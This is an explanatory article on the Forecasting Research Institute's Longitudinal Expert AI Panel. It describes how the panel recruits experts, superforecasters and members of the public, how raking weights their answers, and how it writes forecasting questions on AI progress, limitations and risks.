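# The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel: how it recruits, questions and re-surveys its forecasters

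## What the panel is and why it was set up

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a recurring survey about the future of artificial intelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions and how to judge those predictions, has run it roughly once a month since June 2025. The respondents are computer scientists, economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, people with a record of accurate forecasting, and a large sample of the American public. Each round, which FRI calls a wave, has five or six questions, usually on one theme. Respondents answer with numbers and add a written explanation, called a rationale. FRI plans to continue for at least three years and to ask the same people some of the questions again, which will show who has changed their mind and, as events unfold, whose forecasts were right.

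### Origins and funding

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) says in *About FRI* that its work builds on that of its chief scientist, Philip Tetlock. Tetlock is a professor at the University of Pennsylvania whose forecasting tournaments identified unusually accurate predictors. The institute also assembles panels on nuclear risk and bioweapons. In September 2026 it launched a dashboard on which AI models make the forecasts, and introduced it in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

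The main account of LEAP's design is the launch paper by Connacher Murphy, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, which FRI released on 10 November 2025 as Working Paper 5. Eleven of its 23 authors, including Murphy and Rosenberg, list FRI as their affiliation. The corresponding author, Ezra Karger, lists the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago as an affiliation. Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026) also identifies him as FRI's director of research. The paper's authors also include Tetlock and ten other university researchers, among them Arvind Narayanan and Matthew Salganik of Princeton, Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford, Florian Tramèr of ETH Zürich and Robert Seamans of New York University.

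Craig Falls, an individual donor, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy funded the panel. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,071,000 over two years, under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. The survey is planned to run for three years, one year longer than the grant.

Murphy and colleagues say FRI set up the panel because policymakers consult experts about new technologies, but the bold claims they hear in public debate about AI are seldom forecasts that anyone could check. FRI therefore sought out the experts policymakers would be most likely to call and asked them for figures and dates.

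### Forecasts, medians and questions with an answer

A prediction that governments will "probably" clamp down on powerful AI "soon" is so vague that it can hardly be wrong. A numerical forecast replaces those words with a quantity or a probability. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of Wave 9, reports panelists' forecasts of when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance that this would happen by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034.

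The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked from lowest to highest. A few extreme answers barely change it, but they can change an average a lot. "The median expert" is shorthand for that middle position rather than a particular person, and an expert who gives the median answer to one question may give an extreme answer to the next.

The same question is an example of what forecasters call a resolvable question, which has rules, fixed in advance, for deciding how it came out. FRI closed Wave 9 on 10 June 2026. Two days later the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models from the AI company Anthropic. FRI left the question open because it concerned restrictions on release and Anthropic had already released both models, though a newspaper reader might well have said that a government had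 restricted an AI model. Fixed rules let FRI hold every forecaster to one standard, but they can also exclude an event very close to the one that readers care about.

Most of LEAP's superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in some year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. The others did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. FRI recruited from a list maintained by Good Judgment Inc., the company behind the site. Murphy and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and others, which found that superforecasters stayed accurate over several years, so their scores are unlikely to be the result of luck in a single year. Their record comes from geopolitics, however, and LEAP can test whether their skill carries over to AI.

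### What was wrong with earlier surveys

Researchers had been surveying AI experts for more than a decade before LEAP. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom published a survey in 2014 that mapped the range of expert opinion. A 2018 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues went further by asking machine-learning researchers to forecast specific milestones in AI progress. Later surveys, including a large one that Grace and colleagues published in 2024, reused those questions with small changes. Most of these surveys recruited people who had published at leading machine-learning and computer-science conferences. Murphy and colleagues present LEAP as a continuation of these efforts and base their case for a new design on five problems.

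The people who answer an expert survey may not represent the people whose views matter. Conference authors are a narrow group. They know how AI systems work, but an economist may know more about how quickly firms will adopt them. The group narrows further because some kinds of expert are more likely to reply. Müller and Bostrom found that experts in theoretical AI were more likely to reply and more likely to worry about harm from AI. In the 2018 survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations than people who did not reply. Those traits were associated with more optimistic views about the timing of human-level machine intelligence. Earlier researchers often reported such differences without correcting for them. FRI recruits from four professions and weights the experts' answers so that the respondents resemble the people it set out to survey.

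Views also change, and a survey that researchers run once records them at only one point in time. Running it again with a fresh sample gives a *repeated cross-section*, which tracks the group but not its members. If the average probability that respondents give to some event rises from 30% to 40% between two such surveys, people may have changed their minds, or the second sample may have included more people who had favored higher probabilities all along. In a *panel survey*, researchers question the same people each time, so they can tell these cases apart. They can also detect changes that an average hides, such as when half the panel goes up by ten points and the other half goes down by ten. Some earlier researchers came close to this by matching a subset of their respondents to answers from the 2018 survey, but Murphy and colleagues describe LEAP as the first continuous panel survey of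 AI experts. Panels are subject to *attrition*, meaning that members drop out, and those who remain may think differently from those who left.

Ambiguous wording is another problem. The Pew Research Center asked people for their opinions about AI's effects over the next twenty years without tying the answers to anything measurable, so two respondents with opposite expectations could both claim in 2045 to have been right. LEAP's panelists see the resolution criteria while they are forecasting. But so many respondents misread an unclear question about the use of AI during school hours that FRI dropped it from its first analysis.

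Another problem is that earlier surveys often asked about outcomes ten, twenty or fifty years away, and nobody making policy now can wait that long to learn which experts to trust. FRI mixes long-range questions with others that resolve soon, some as early as the end of 2025, in the hope that early accuracy will help identify the people whose long-range views deserve attention. This is the least secure of the five answers. The early results can show whether accurate forecasters hold different beliefs about 2040 from everyone else, but not whether those beliefs are better, because skill at forecasting next year may not extend to the next fifteen. Murphy and colleagues present the link as something to explore.

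The last problem is that forecasting is tiring, and a respondent who gains nothing from accuracy may answer carelessly or use the survey to send a message, for example by overstating a danger to encourage regulation. FRI supplies background data with each question, pays people for taking part and adds prizes for accuracy. It calculates the prizes with *proper scoring rules*, formulas under which forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they actually believe. An expert who completes every survey in a year receives $2,000, a superforecaster $1,000, and a member of the public $8 per survey. In the first three waves the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster 90. Both times are much longer than the ten to fifteen minutes Pew aims for in surveys of its own national panel, though time spent is only indirect evidence of care and no evidence of honesty.

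### From a tournament to a survey

FRI had already questioned experts more intensively in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast long-term risks to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they were rewarded for persuasive argument as well as for accuracy. They worked in teams, debated one another's reasoning and could skip some of the questions.

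LEAP gives every panelist the same short set of questions, which FRI expects an expert to finish in 30 to 40 minutes. It has no teams, organised debate or optional questions. The survey's aims largely explain the change. Few prominent researchers would agree to months of team discussion, let alone three years of it. When forecasters choose their own questions, a difference between two groups' scores may come from the questions they picked. Debate also makes people's answers depend on one another, while the usual argument for combining many forecasts, the "wisdom of the crowd", assumes that people judge independently and that their errors partly cancel out.

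A drawback is that LEAP panelists never have to answer an opponent's best objection. FRI gives prizes for the best rationales, which human judges and language models select using criteria that FRI keeps private to prevent gaming. But explaining a forecast well is a weaker test than defending it in a live argument. The forecasts are also not fully independent, because FRI publishes the results of each wave, and Murphy and colleagues expect panelists to compare their forecasts with other people's. By the second year, a panelist who changes an answer may be reacting to news about AI or to the rest of the panel.

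### The first ten waves

FRI completed ten waves between June 2025 and early July 2026, slightly fewer than the twelve a year on which it bases its payments.

| Wave | Theme | Field dates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General predictions about AI progress | June to August 2025 |
| 2 | AI in science and medicine | 18 August to 15 September 2025 |
| 3 | Adoption and social impact | Finished by 10 November 2025 |
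| 4 | AI research and development | 20 November to 20 December 2025 |
| 5, 6 and 7 | Security and geopolitics; economic effects of AI; robotics | Between late December 2025 and mid-April 2026 |
| 8 | AI timelines and long-term impact | 20 April to 11 May 2026 |
| 9 | Major risks | 19 May to 10 June 2026 |
| 10 | Benefits of AI | 16 June to 7 July 2026 |

*Wave 2* (2025), a report by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), covers answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Of the experts, 97 worked at policy think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry. FRI's posts on Waves 4, 9 and 10 do not state how many people replied. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that 264 experts and superforecasters completed both Wave 1 and Wave 8.

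The themes follow particular disputes. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* explains that FRI staff wrote the Wave 4 questions about a mechanism some experts expect to transform the field, in which AI speeds up its own development and capabilities then grow explosively. FRI designed Wave 10, on health, wealth and life satisfaction, as a counterpoint to Wave 9, which covered catastrophe, cybercrime and authoritarian rule.

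Many questions in those two waves were conditional, with panelists giving one forecast for slow AI progress by 2030 and another for rapid progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, for example, the median expert expects 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 after slow progress and 500,000 after rapid progress. Only one of these scenarios can happen, so the forecasts for the other can never be checked against events, and neither can the predicted difference of more than a million deaths.

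The variety of themes has also limited how much FRI could use the panel's fixed membership. Each wave has five or six questions, with new ones nearly every time, so panelists had answered several dozen before FRI first repeated one in Wave 8, nine months after originally asking it. Until then, LEAP had worked much like a series of one-off monthly surveys of the same people.

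## Who was invited, who joined and how answers are weighted

LEAP's members stay on from wave to wave, so any slant in who joined at the start can affect three years of results. FRI could not draw a random sample of AI experts because nobody keeps a register of them. Instead, it built its own *sampling frame*, the list from which it would invite people, using about a dozen sources with different criteria for expertise, from citation counts to a job at a well-funded company. Most people on the list never joined. Those who did differ from the rest in ways that FRI measured and then tried to correct with weights.

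### Where the names came from

To select computer scientists, FRI began with OpenAlex, a database of academic citations. It took papers on AI and computer vision from 2012 or later that had at least 30 citations, and picked the 200 authors with the most citations in total. Because this ranking favours long careers, FRI made another for people whose first publication was at most twelve years old. It divided each paper's citations by the paper's age, added up the results for each author and took the top 100. The median member of the combined group of 300 has about 138,000 citations. FRI defined AI papers broadly, including topics such as reinforcement learning and transfer learning, but also the use of machine learning to forecast solar radiation and to prospect for minerals. Some heavily cited authors may therefore know a great deal about applying AI in one field but have given little thought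 to where AI as a whole is going.

Younger researchers could also enter through NeurIPS and ICLR, two leading machine-learning conferences. FRI scored each accepted paper by multiplying each reviewer's rating by that reviewer's stated confidence, summing the products and dividing by N^0.9, where N is the number of reviews. Dividing by N would give an ordinary average, but the smaller exponent slightly favors papers with more reviews. If two papers have the same average, one with six reviews scores about 7% higher than one with three. FRI invited the first authors of the top papers since 2021, or the next author if it could not find an address, and took more names from recent conferences than older ones. In a later round, it added the eight top-ranked AI professors at each of ten leading universities.

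FRI found the economists mainly through RePEc, a database of economics research. It searched for papers on technological change that mentioned AI in the title, abstract or keywords, ranked the authors by citations and invited those in the top 300 whose contact details were public. A broader search on innovation and economic growth supplied 57 more. FRI had meant to stop at 50 and attributes the extra seven to a clerical error. These searches went much further down the rankings than the one for computer scientists, so FRI kept only people who had at least 400 citations or belonged to one of the top 50 institutions, which left 323. It then added 60 current and former members of the US Economic Experts Panel, who are prominent economists from all parts of the discipline and need not have studied AI. Later it invited speakers and listed attendees from events on the economics of AI, including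 some run by OpenAI, the National Bureau of Economic Research and several regional Federal Reserve Banks.

To find people in industry, FRI ranked AI developers by the computing power they had used to train their models, and separately by their models' scores on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. It looked for the main contributors to each developer's recent models, aiming for ten people from each of the top five developers in each ranking and six from each of the next ten. Some companies name few of their staff, and FRI ended up with 209 people instead of the planned 220. Its other industry source was Crunchbase, a financial database, which it searched for private AI-related companies that had raised at least $500 million, such as Databricks, Waymo and Anduril. FRI planned to choose 550 engineers and researchers at random, 25 from each of the ten best-funded companies and 15 from each of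 the next twenty, but Crunchbase had no contact details for ten of the thirty companies, which left 370 people. The Crunchbase group outnumbers the model builders in FRI's first list of industry invitees, and many of its members work with AI every day without helping to build the largest language models.

The policy group came from 62 think tanks, or AI programmes within larger think tanks, that appeared on either of two published lists. FRI picked five researchers at random from each, or everyone it could find where there were fewer than five. If an institution had several AI programmes, FRI sampled each one separately. When replies were slow, FRI invited 20 more people from each institution where 10% or fewer had responded, and 10 more from each where between 10% and 20% had. It also approached the staff of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

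Two further sources were not limited to one profession. FRI invited people from *TIME* magazine's 2023 and 2024 lists of the 100 most influential people in AI, which together name 173 different people, and sorted them into the four groups where they fitted. Twelve of them joined. FRI also asked invited experts to recommend others, which led to 172 more invitations. People usually recommend others from their own circle, so FRI asked each expert for two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. This should widen the range of opinion, although experts will still tend to name people they know of and take seriously. A recommended person also had to meet the criteria for one of the other sources or have more than 1,000 citations, or more than 300 for doctoral students and postgraduate researchers. FRI turned away only seven of those who enrolled through recommendations.

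### The superforecasters and the public

FRI invited 67 superforecasters, and 60 of them took part. No other group in LEAP came close to that rate.

Members of the public came from CloudResearch Connect, an online platform through which researchers recruit paid participants. FRI approached about 2,600 people who had been especially engaged in its earlier projects, some of which lasted several weeks, so they were not a random sample of the platform's users. Too few older Republicans and people without a college degree responded, so FRI recruited more of both. About 1,400 people answered at least one of the first three waves.

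The public sample is unusual in a way its demographics do not reveal, because many of its members had practised forecasting before LEAP began. Murphy and colleagues could match 832 of them to their record on 24 earlier questions about events less than six months away, such as the closing price of Meta's shares on a given day. They split the sample into a more accurate and a less accurate group and compared the two on 68 forecasts about AI. The groups did not differ significantly on half the forecasts. The more accurate group expected less progress on 28% and more on 22%. Forecasting skill therefore seems to have no consistent link with optimism about AI within this sample, which is some reassurance that a less practised public would not be much more optimistic or pessimistic. This evidence is indirect, because even the less accurate group had finished a demanding forecasting project.

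FRI also excluded people who made little effort, meaning those who both averaged under 15 minutes per survey and wrote rationales averaging fewer than ten words. In the first three waves, this removed two experts and 35 members of the public. FRI did not exclude people for speed alone, because several panelists decline to answer certain questions, saying they have inside information.

### How many experts accepted

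FRI added experts to its list when the first invitations brought in too few people. The initial frame is the original list, and the full frame also includes the later additions. Murphy and colleagues count anyone who completed at least one survey as a participant. The totals and percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Expert group | Initial frame | Full frame | Participants | Participants as share of full frame |
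|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 454 | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 391 | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 561 | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 367 | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| All experts | 1,773 | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

About 7% of the invited experts took part. The rate in industry was half that, even though FRI nearly tripled its industry list. The overall rate is low partly because FRI sent extra invitations to think tanks where few people had replied, which made the policy group more varied. A low rate doesn't prove that the results are biased, but the 93% who didn't take part could have very different views from those who did.

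Elsewhere, the paper gives the number of experts as 339, which is 59 more than in the table, and Murphy and colleagues do not explain the difference. The larger total consists of 76 computer scientists, 76 people in industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. FRI reclassified people by the job they reported when they enrolled, so a much-cited academic who now works at an AI company counts as industry. That explains why the groups change size, but not why the total does. Experts who joined on a colleague's recommendation might account for some of the gap, if the table leaves them out. If all 339 came from the 4,013 people in the full frame, the response rate would be 8.4%, which is not a large change.

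Of the 76 computer scientists who joined, 41 are professors, and 30 of those work at a top-20 institution. Twenty-three had a top-rated paper at one of the two conferences. Only ten are among the 200 most-cited authors with whom FRI began its search, and the median for the whole group is 7,100 citations. Murphy and colleagues report no clear difference in prominence between invitees and respondents. Their evidence is that the top-cited computer scientists who responded average 120,000 citations, while those invited average 148,000. This shows that the most famous of them were not much more likely to refuse, but the comparison covers only top-cited researchers, so it does not mean that the typical computer scientist on the panel is famous.

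In the industry group, 20 of the 76 people work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Of the 68 economists, 54 are professors. Of the 119 policy researchers, 75 come from 17 organisations with widely varying outlooks, including Brookings, RAND, the AI Now Institute and the Future of Life Institute.

### Two groups that responded differently

Invitees and respondents were similar in experience and gender. Half the respondents had more than ten years' experience in their field, against 56% of invitees, and the share of men was almost the same. But people with ties to Effective Altruism made up 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents, while staff of top AI labs made up 18% of invitees and 8% of respondents. At face value, an expert with ties to Effective Altruism was about 2.4 times as likely to take part as one without, and an expert at a top lab was about 40% as likely as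 one elsewhere. These ratios are rough because the respondents include later invitees and recommended experts who were not in the group FRI used as its benchmark.

Effective Altruism is a philosophical and social movement about using money and effort to do the most good. Many people in it regard advanced AI as a serious danger, so a panel with twice the expected share of them might give different forecasts from other experts. FRI used a deliberately loose definition, which counts anyone who publicly endorses the movement, describes themselves as part of it or close to it, has ever had funding ties to it personally or through their employer, or works on AI safety, global catastrophic risks or existential risks. A sceptical researcher at a think tank that once took a grant from a donor in the movement would count, as would an AI safety specialist who dislikes Effective Altruism. Murphy and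 colleagues describe the result as an upper bound and note that people in the movement disagree with one another about a great deal.

Part of the gap may also come from how FRI could measure these ties. It can ask people who enrol how they see themselves, but it has only public information about people who ignored the invitation, so it would miss any private sympathisers among them.

FRI defines the top labs as the ten organisations behind the 20 models that took the most computing power to train. Their staff are the most likely to have seen systems that the public has not, so their absence matters more than that of the same number of other experts. The panel may also lose some of what these staff know when members decline questions because of inside information.

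### How raking works

FRI weighted the answers so that respondents would resemble the people it invited on seven traits: years of experience, age, ties to Effective Altruism, gender, continent, education and employment at a top lab. Answers from groups that were too common among respondents counted for less. FRI used *raking*, a standard method in opinion polling, which adjusts the weights for one trait at a time and repeats the process until all the totals are close to their targets. It could not adjust for each combination of traits separately because most combinations contained nobody.

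Suppose that 28 people in a hypothetical sample of 100 have ties to Effective Altruism and the target is 14%. Each of the 28 gets a weight of 14/28 = 0.5, and each of the other 72 gets 86/72, or about 1.19. The weighted total is still 100, and people with ties now make up 14% of it.

The researcher next adjusts for employment at top labs. Suppose that eight of the 100 people work at one, four with ties to Effective Altruism and four without. Under the new weights they count as (4 × 0.5) + (4 × 1.194) = 6.78 people, and the target is 18. The researcher therefore multiplies the weight of every lab employee by 18/6.78, or about 2.66, and the weight of everyone else by 82/93.22, or about 0.88. The lab share is now correct, but the share of people with ties has risen to 15.9%, above its target, because four of them work at labs and gained weight. The researcher then returns to the first trait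 and repeats the cycle.

| Stage | Weighted share with ties to Effective Altruism | Weighted share at top labs |
|---|---|---|
| Before weighting | 28% | 8% |
| After adjusting for ties | 14% | 6.8% |
| After adjusting for labs | 15.9% | 18% |
| After adjusting for ties again | 14% | 17.7% |
| After adjusting for labs again | 14.1% | 18% |
| Target | 14% | 18% |

Each round disturbs the other trait less than the one before, and the weights settle after a few more rounds. A person with ties who works outside the labs ends up with a weight of about 0.38, and a lab employee without ties with about 3.31. The lab employee's answer therefore counts nearly nine times as much as the other person's. Four people carry 13% of the total weight, so if one of them holds eccentric views, the overall result will shift noticeably. Statisticians often express this loss of precision as an effective sample size,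 the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 76, meaning the weighted estimate is about as imprecise as one from 76 equally weighted people.

FRI recruited extra Republicans over 50 and extra people with little formal education before weighting the public sample, because otherwise a handful of people in either group would have had to represent millions. It weights the public sample to match the US population on age, gender, race or ethnicity, household income, education and political party. It does not weight the superforecasters.

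### What FRI weights the experts towards

FRI bases its expert targets on the people it invited in the first round. Later invitees and recommended experts receive weights like everyone else, but they do not affect the targets. Without this rule, each extra batch of invitations to a reluctant group would have changed the population the panel is supposed to resemble.

The targets still depend on FRI's choices. FRI sought ten people at each leading lab and five at each think tank, and different numbers would have changed the share of invitees at top labs (18%) and the share with ties to Effective Altruism (14%). FRI also gives each of the four professions a quarter of the total weight, although it invited different numbers from each. The 119 policy researchers therefore count as much in total as the 68 economists, and "the median expert" is the midpoint of a hypothetical population in which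 economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy researchers are equally common.

Murphy and colleagues compare the Wave 1 respondents with the targets before and after weighting:

| Characteristic | Before weighting | After weighting | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties to Effective Altruism | 28% | 12% | 14% |
| Works at a top AI lab | 8% | 16% | 18% |
| Based in North America | 67% | 62% | 60% |
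| Works in industry | 23% | 25% | 25% |
| Postgraduate degree | 77% | 79% | 75% |
| Male | 78% | 78% | 77% |
| Mean age in years | 37 | 40 | 40 |
| Mean experience in years | 12 | 13 | 14 |

Weighting nearly eliminates the two big discrepancies, but the match is not exact, and the share with a postgraduate degree moves slightly further from its target. Raking that runs to completion reproduces every target share, so something must have prevented an exact match here. FRI may have capped the largest weights, as pollsters often do, or calculated the weights for the whole panel rather than for Wave 1 alone. Either would be reasonable, and the remaining errors of two to four percentage points are small compared with the ones that weighting removed.

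### How much the weights changed the forecasts

To test whether weighting mattered, Murphy and colleagues calculated each question's median forecast with and without weights. They subtracted the unweighted median from the weighted one and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the unweighted forecasts, a measure of how widely the answers spread. This puts differences in dollars, dates and percentages on one scale. A value of 0.1 means that weighting raised the median by a tenth of a standard deviation.

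Among experts, the median shift was zero in each of the first three waves. The largest fall was 0.38 standard deviations, in Wave 2, and the largest rise was 0.28, in Wave 3. Among the public, the largest fall was 0.21 and the largest rise was 0.15. The combined results did not change meaningfully when FRI reduced the weight of respondents with ties to Effective Altruism to match their share of invitees.

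The typical shift is reassuringly small, but the largest shifts are not negligible. If the forecasts on a question had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a shift of 0.38 standard deviations would move the median by nearly eight points. Dividing by the standard deviation can also make a shift look smaller than it is, because a few extreme answers inflate the standard deviation but hardly affect the median. Some of the zero shifts probably arise because people like round numbers. When many respondents answer 10% or 20%, the median can stay the same after weighting even though the balance of opinion around it has changed.

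A more substantive reason for the small shifts is that weighting can move a result only if the people who gain weight answer differently from those who lose it. Murphy and colleagues compared the professions' unweighted answers and found few statistically significant differences. On most of these questions, respondents with ties to Effective Altruism cannot have clustered very heavily on one side of the median either. But the test covers only the first three waves, which dealt with general progress, science and adoption. Wave 9 asked about major risks, the subject on which people who work on existential risk seem most likely to differ from their colleagues. A zero shift on questions about electricity use or drug discovery is weak evidence about how weighting would affect answers on those risks.

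### Opinions that weights cannot see

Suppose FRI invites 1,000 economists. Half expect AI to transform the economy and half expect it to change little, and the two groups are identical in age, gender, education and every other trait that FRI measures. The believers find a monthly survey about AI more appealing, so 10% accept, compared with 5% of the doubters. The panel then has 50 believers and 25 doubters, so two-thirds of its members expect a transformation, although only half of the invitees do. Raking would leave all the weights at 1, because the sample already matches its targets, and the sensitivity test would show no shift.

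A small shift therefore suggests that the traits FRI measured do not distort the medians much, but willingness to join could still be related to opinion. Enthusiasm for AI is only one possible reason to accept. LEAP involves half an hour or more of numerical forecasting every month, and the fee, though large for a survey, may mean little to a senior researcher at an AI company. People who like making numerical forecasts probably joined more readily than people who think them pointless, and the two groups may also have different views on AI. The direction of the resulting error is hard to guess.

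Non-participation is hardest to correct for at the top labs. Raking roughly doubled the influence of the lab employees who took part, which assumes that they think like the colleagues who didn't. If the people closest to the newest systems were too busy to take part, or too constrained by confidentiality, then FRI gave extra weight to employees who work further from those systems.

Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that "our set of target variables might not capture all the variation in opinion" and that some experts outside the frame may hold views that nobody inside it does. They also use "representative" in a narrow sense. They chose a frame that they believe comes close to the experts policymakers are most inclined to consult, then weighted the respondents to match that frame's observable traits. Their claim to be representative therefore applies to FRI's list, and a critic who would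 have drawn up a different list can accept all the statistics and still reject the result as a picture of expert opinion.

Surveying the same people repeatedly, the panel's main innovation, does not correct selection bias either, because it cannot bring in those who refused at the outset, and attrition can make the group even more selective. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists selection bias among the limitations of expert surveys and says that LEAP tries to address some of those limitations through repeated surveys. A better check is to recruit other experts by another route and see whether they give similar answers. This became possible for economists when Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) reported a separate survey in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

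## Turning open answers into forecasting questions: the limits of AI systems

FRI staff write nearly all of LEAP's questions, but panelists supply the options for a few. The first of these began in Wave 1, when FRI asked respondents to describe in their own words the main cognitive limitations of AI systems in 2025. It also asked which limitations AI experts would identify as the main ones by 2030. FRI sorted the answers under seven headings and asked for a forecast about each in Wave 2.

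### From free text to seven headings

FRI defined a cognitive limitation as a deficiency in AI's capabilities that constrains its economic value or real-world impact. Respondents could answer in prose or with a list. People tend to answer open questions with the same few familiar things, so FRI rewarded originality. It offered ten $200 prizes for the best rationales in the survey and told panelists they were likely to win one if they proposed an important limitation that few others would mention but many would accept on reflection.

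In Wave 2, FRI asked what percentage of LEAP's expert panelists would agree, by the end of 2030, that each limitation was serious. It plans to find out in January 2031 by asking the experts to choose "Agree" or "Disagree" for each one. The forecasts are therefore predicted shares of a vote, not probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these results for experts:

| Limitation | Meaning | Median forecast | Middle half of forecasts |
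|---|---|---|---|
| Metacognition and continual learning | AI cannot reliably notice its own errors, know when to ask for help or keep learning after training | 55% | 30–70% |
| Embodiment | AI copes badly with the physical world and with inputs other than text and images | 50% | 30–75% |
| Generalisation | AI does badly on tasks it has not been trained on | 50% | 25–60% |
| Hallucination | AI gives false information that sounds plausible | 35% | 20–60% |
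| Shallow reasoning | AI reasons poorly outside mathematics and coding | 30% | 20–57% |
| Collaboration between systems | AI systems cannot share out work and coordinate with one another | 30% | 10–40% |
| Long-term memory | AI cannot retain and use information across sessions | 20% | 10–40% |

The medians suggest that experts expect memory to be largely solved and metacognition to remain a problem, but individual experts disagreed widely. On embodiment, a tenth of them predicted that less than 20% of the panel would call it a serious limitation, and another tenth predicted more than 90%. The public's median was between 25% and 35% for every limitation, possibly because many respondents had no firm view on which problems would be harder to fix.

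In their rationales, some panelists argued that more computing power, larger models and more data would fix most of the limitations listed. Others thought the limitations were connected and would persist until researchers invented new kinds of AI system. On embodiment, one forecaster pointed out that a Waymo self-driving car is already a robot that navigates the real world, while a roboticist argued that robots have too little training data. A few panelists also wrote about the future voters, and one expected economists and policymakers in particular to keep worrying about failures on unfamiliar tasks. The forecast therefore depends partly on who is on the panel, and FRI told respondents that it would reweight the votes if the mix of professions changed.

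The examples in FRI's question may have influenced the list. The Wave 1 question gave three examples of limitations: hallucination, short task horizons (difficulty with long tasks) and limited metacognition. Two of the three became headings. FRI used the same procedure for barriers to AI adoption, with an open question in Wave 2 and a forecasting question in Wave 3. The open question gave five examples, and each closely resembles one of the nine barriers on the final list. The examples were fairly obvious, so panelists might have mentioned them anyway. FRI could test whether the examples influenced the answers by omitting them for a random half of respondents.

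Some headings are also very broad. An expert who thinks that AI systems in 2031 will be good at catching their own mistakes but still unable to learn after training has to give a single answer on "metacognition and continual learning". Combining several problems under one heading gives people more reasons to agree, which could be part of why this one received the highest forecast. FRI acknowledged in the question that reasonable people might disagree with its sorting and asked panelists to take the list as it was.

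### Sources, categories and formats

FRI finds most of its questions in academic papers, policy reports, prediction platforms, the public writings of leading AI figures and its own earlier research. Its academic advisers and the panelists also make suggestions. Staff then add a measure, dates and resolution criteria. Murphy and colleagues divide the results into five categories:

| Category | Subject | Example |
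|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Resources that drive AI progress, such as money, electricity and talent | Share of US electricity used to train and run AI |
| Capabilities | Performance on difficult and consequential tasks | Best score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics |
| Adoption | How widely and intensively people use AI | Share of US ride-hailing trips in self-driving vehicles |
| Impacts | Effects on society, such as accidents and lost jobs | Change in the number of white-collar, blue-collar and service jobs |
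| Scenarios | Bundles of outcomes that describe a possible future | Slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 |

Separating what AI systems can do from how quickly firms adopt them helps to locate a forecaster's mistake. If a forecaster expected AI to transform offices by 2027 and it didn't, they may have overestimated the systems' abilities, or judged those correctly but overestimated the speed of adoption.

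Respondents answer in one of three formats. For an event that will either happen or not, they give a probability. For a quantity, they usually give three values, called *quantile forecasts*, which they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. On electricity use in 2030, the experts' median answers were 4.5%, 7% and 12%. The distance between the values shows how unsure people are, and FRI can combine everyone's values into a single distribution. The third format is a point estimate, a single best guess.

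FRI asked for point estimates on the cognitive limitations, which kept a seven-part question short but didn't capture how confident panelists were. A panelist who is sure that the vote will be evenly split and one who has no idea how it will go may both answer 50%.

FRI also intends to repeat some questions once a year to track how forecasters change their minds, and it asks one-off questions to respond quickly to events such as a new model or a policy dispute.

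### A wave built around one mechanism

Most waves cover a broad subject, such as robotics or science, but the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) designed Wave 4 around a single mechanism, the feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development. Because such a loop is hard to measure directly, FRI asked about things that should change if it is under way. FRI has published the main results.

To gauge whether AI can do the work, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked for the best score that any model would achieve on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time FRI published the results, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33% on one set of problems. A reader commenting on FRI's post pointed out that the set was small. When panelists answered, each of the four best models had solved one problem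 out of 15, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts were clearly too cautious, but on a test this small each extra problem adds nearly seven percentage points.

Another question covered the computing power that AI research needs. The median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have a total capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. This is within the International Energy Agency's projected range of 62 to 108.

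FRI also asked about the workforce, because companies whose AI does much of the research should need fewer people:

- People with up to one year's experience made up about 7% of new hires at the top 15 technology companies, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023. The median expert expected the share to stay close to 7% through 2040.
- Leading AI companies were worth $14.2 million per employee in the third quarter of 2025. The median expert expected $20 million by the end of 2030 and $32 million by the end of 2040.
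- The median expert gave a 50% chance that, by the end of 2032, at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would have reported valuations of $10 billion or more.

The last of these is much more demanding than the prediction FRI compares it with. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that ten-person companies worth a billion dollars would appear "pretty soon". FRI required ten times the value with half the staff, and three such companies instead of one, so a panelist could agree with Altman and still give a late date.

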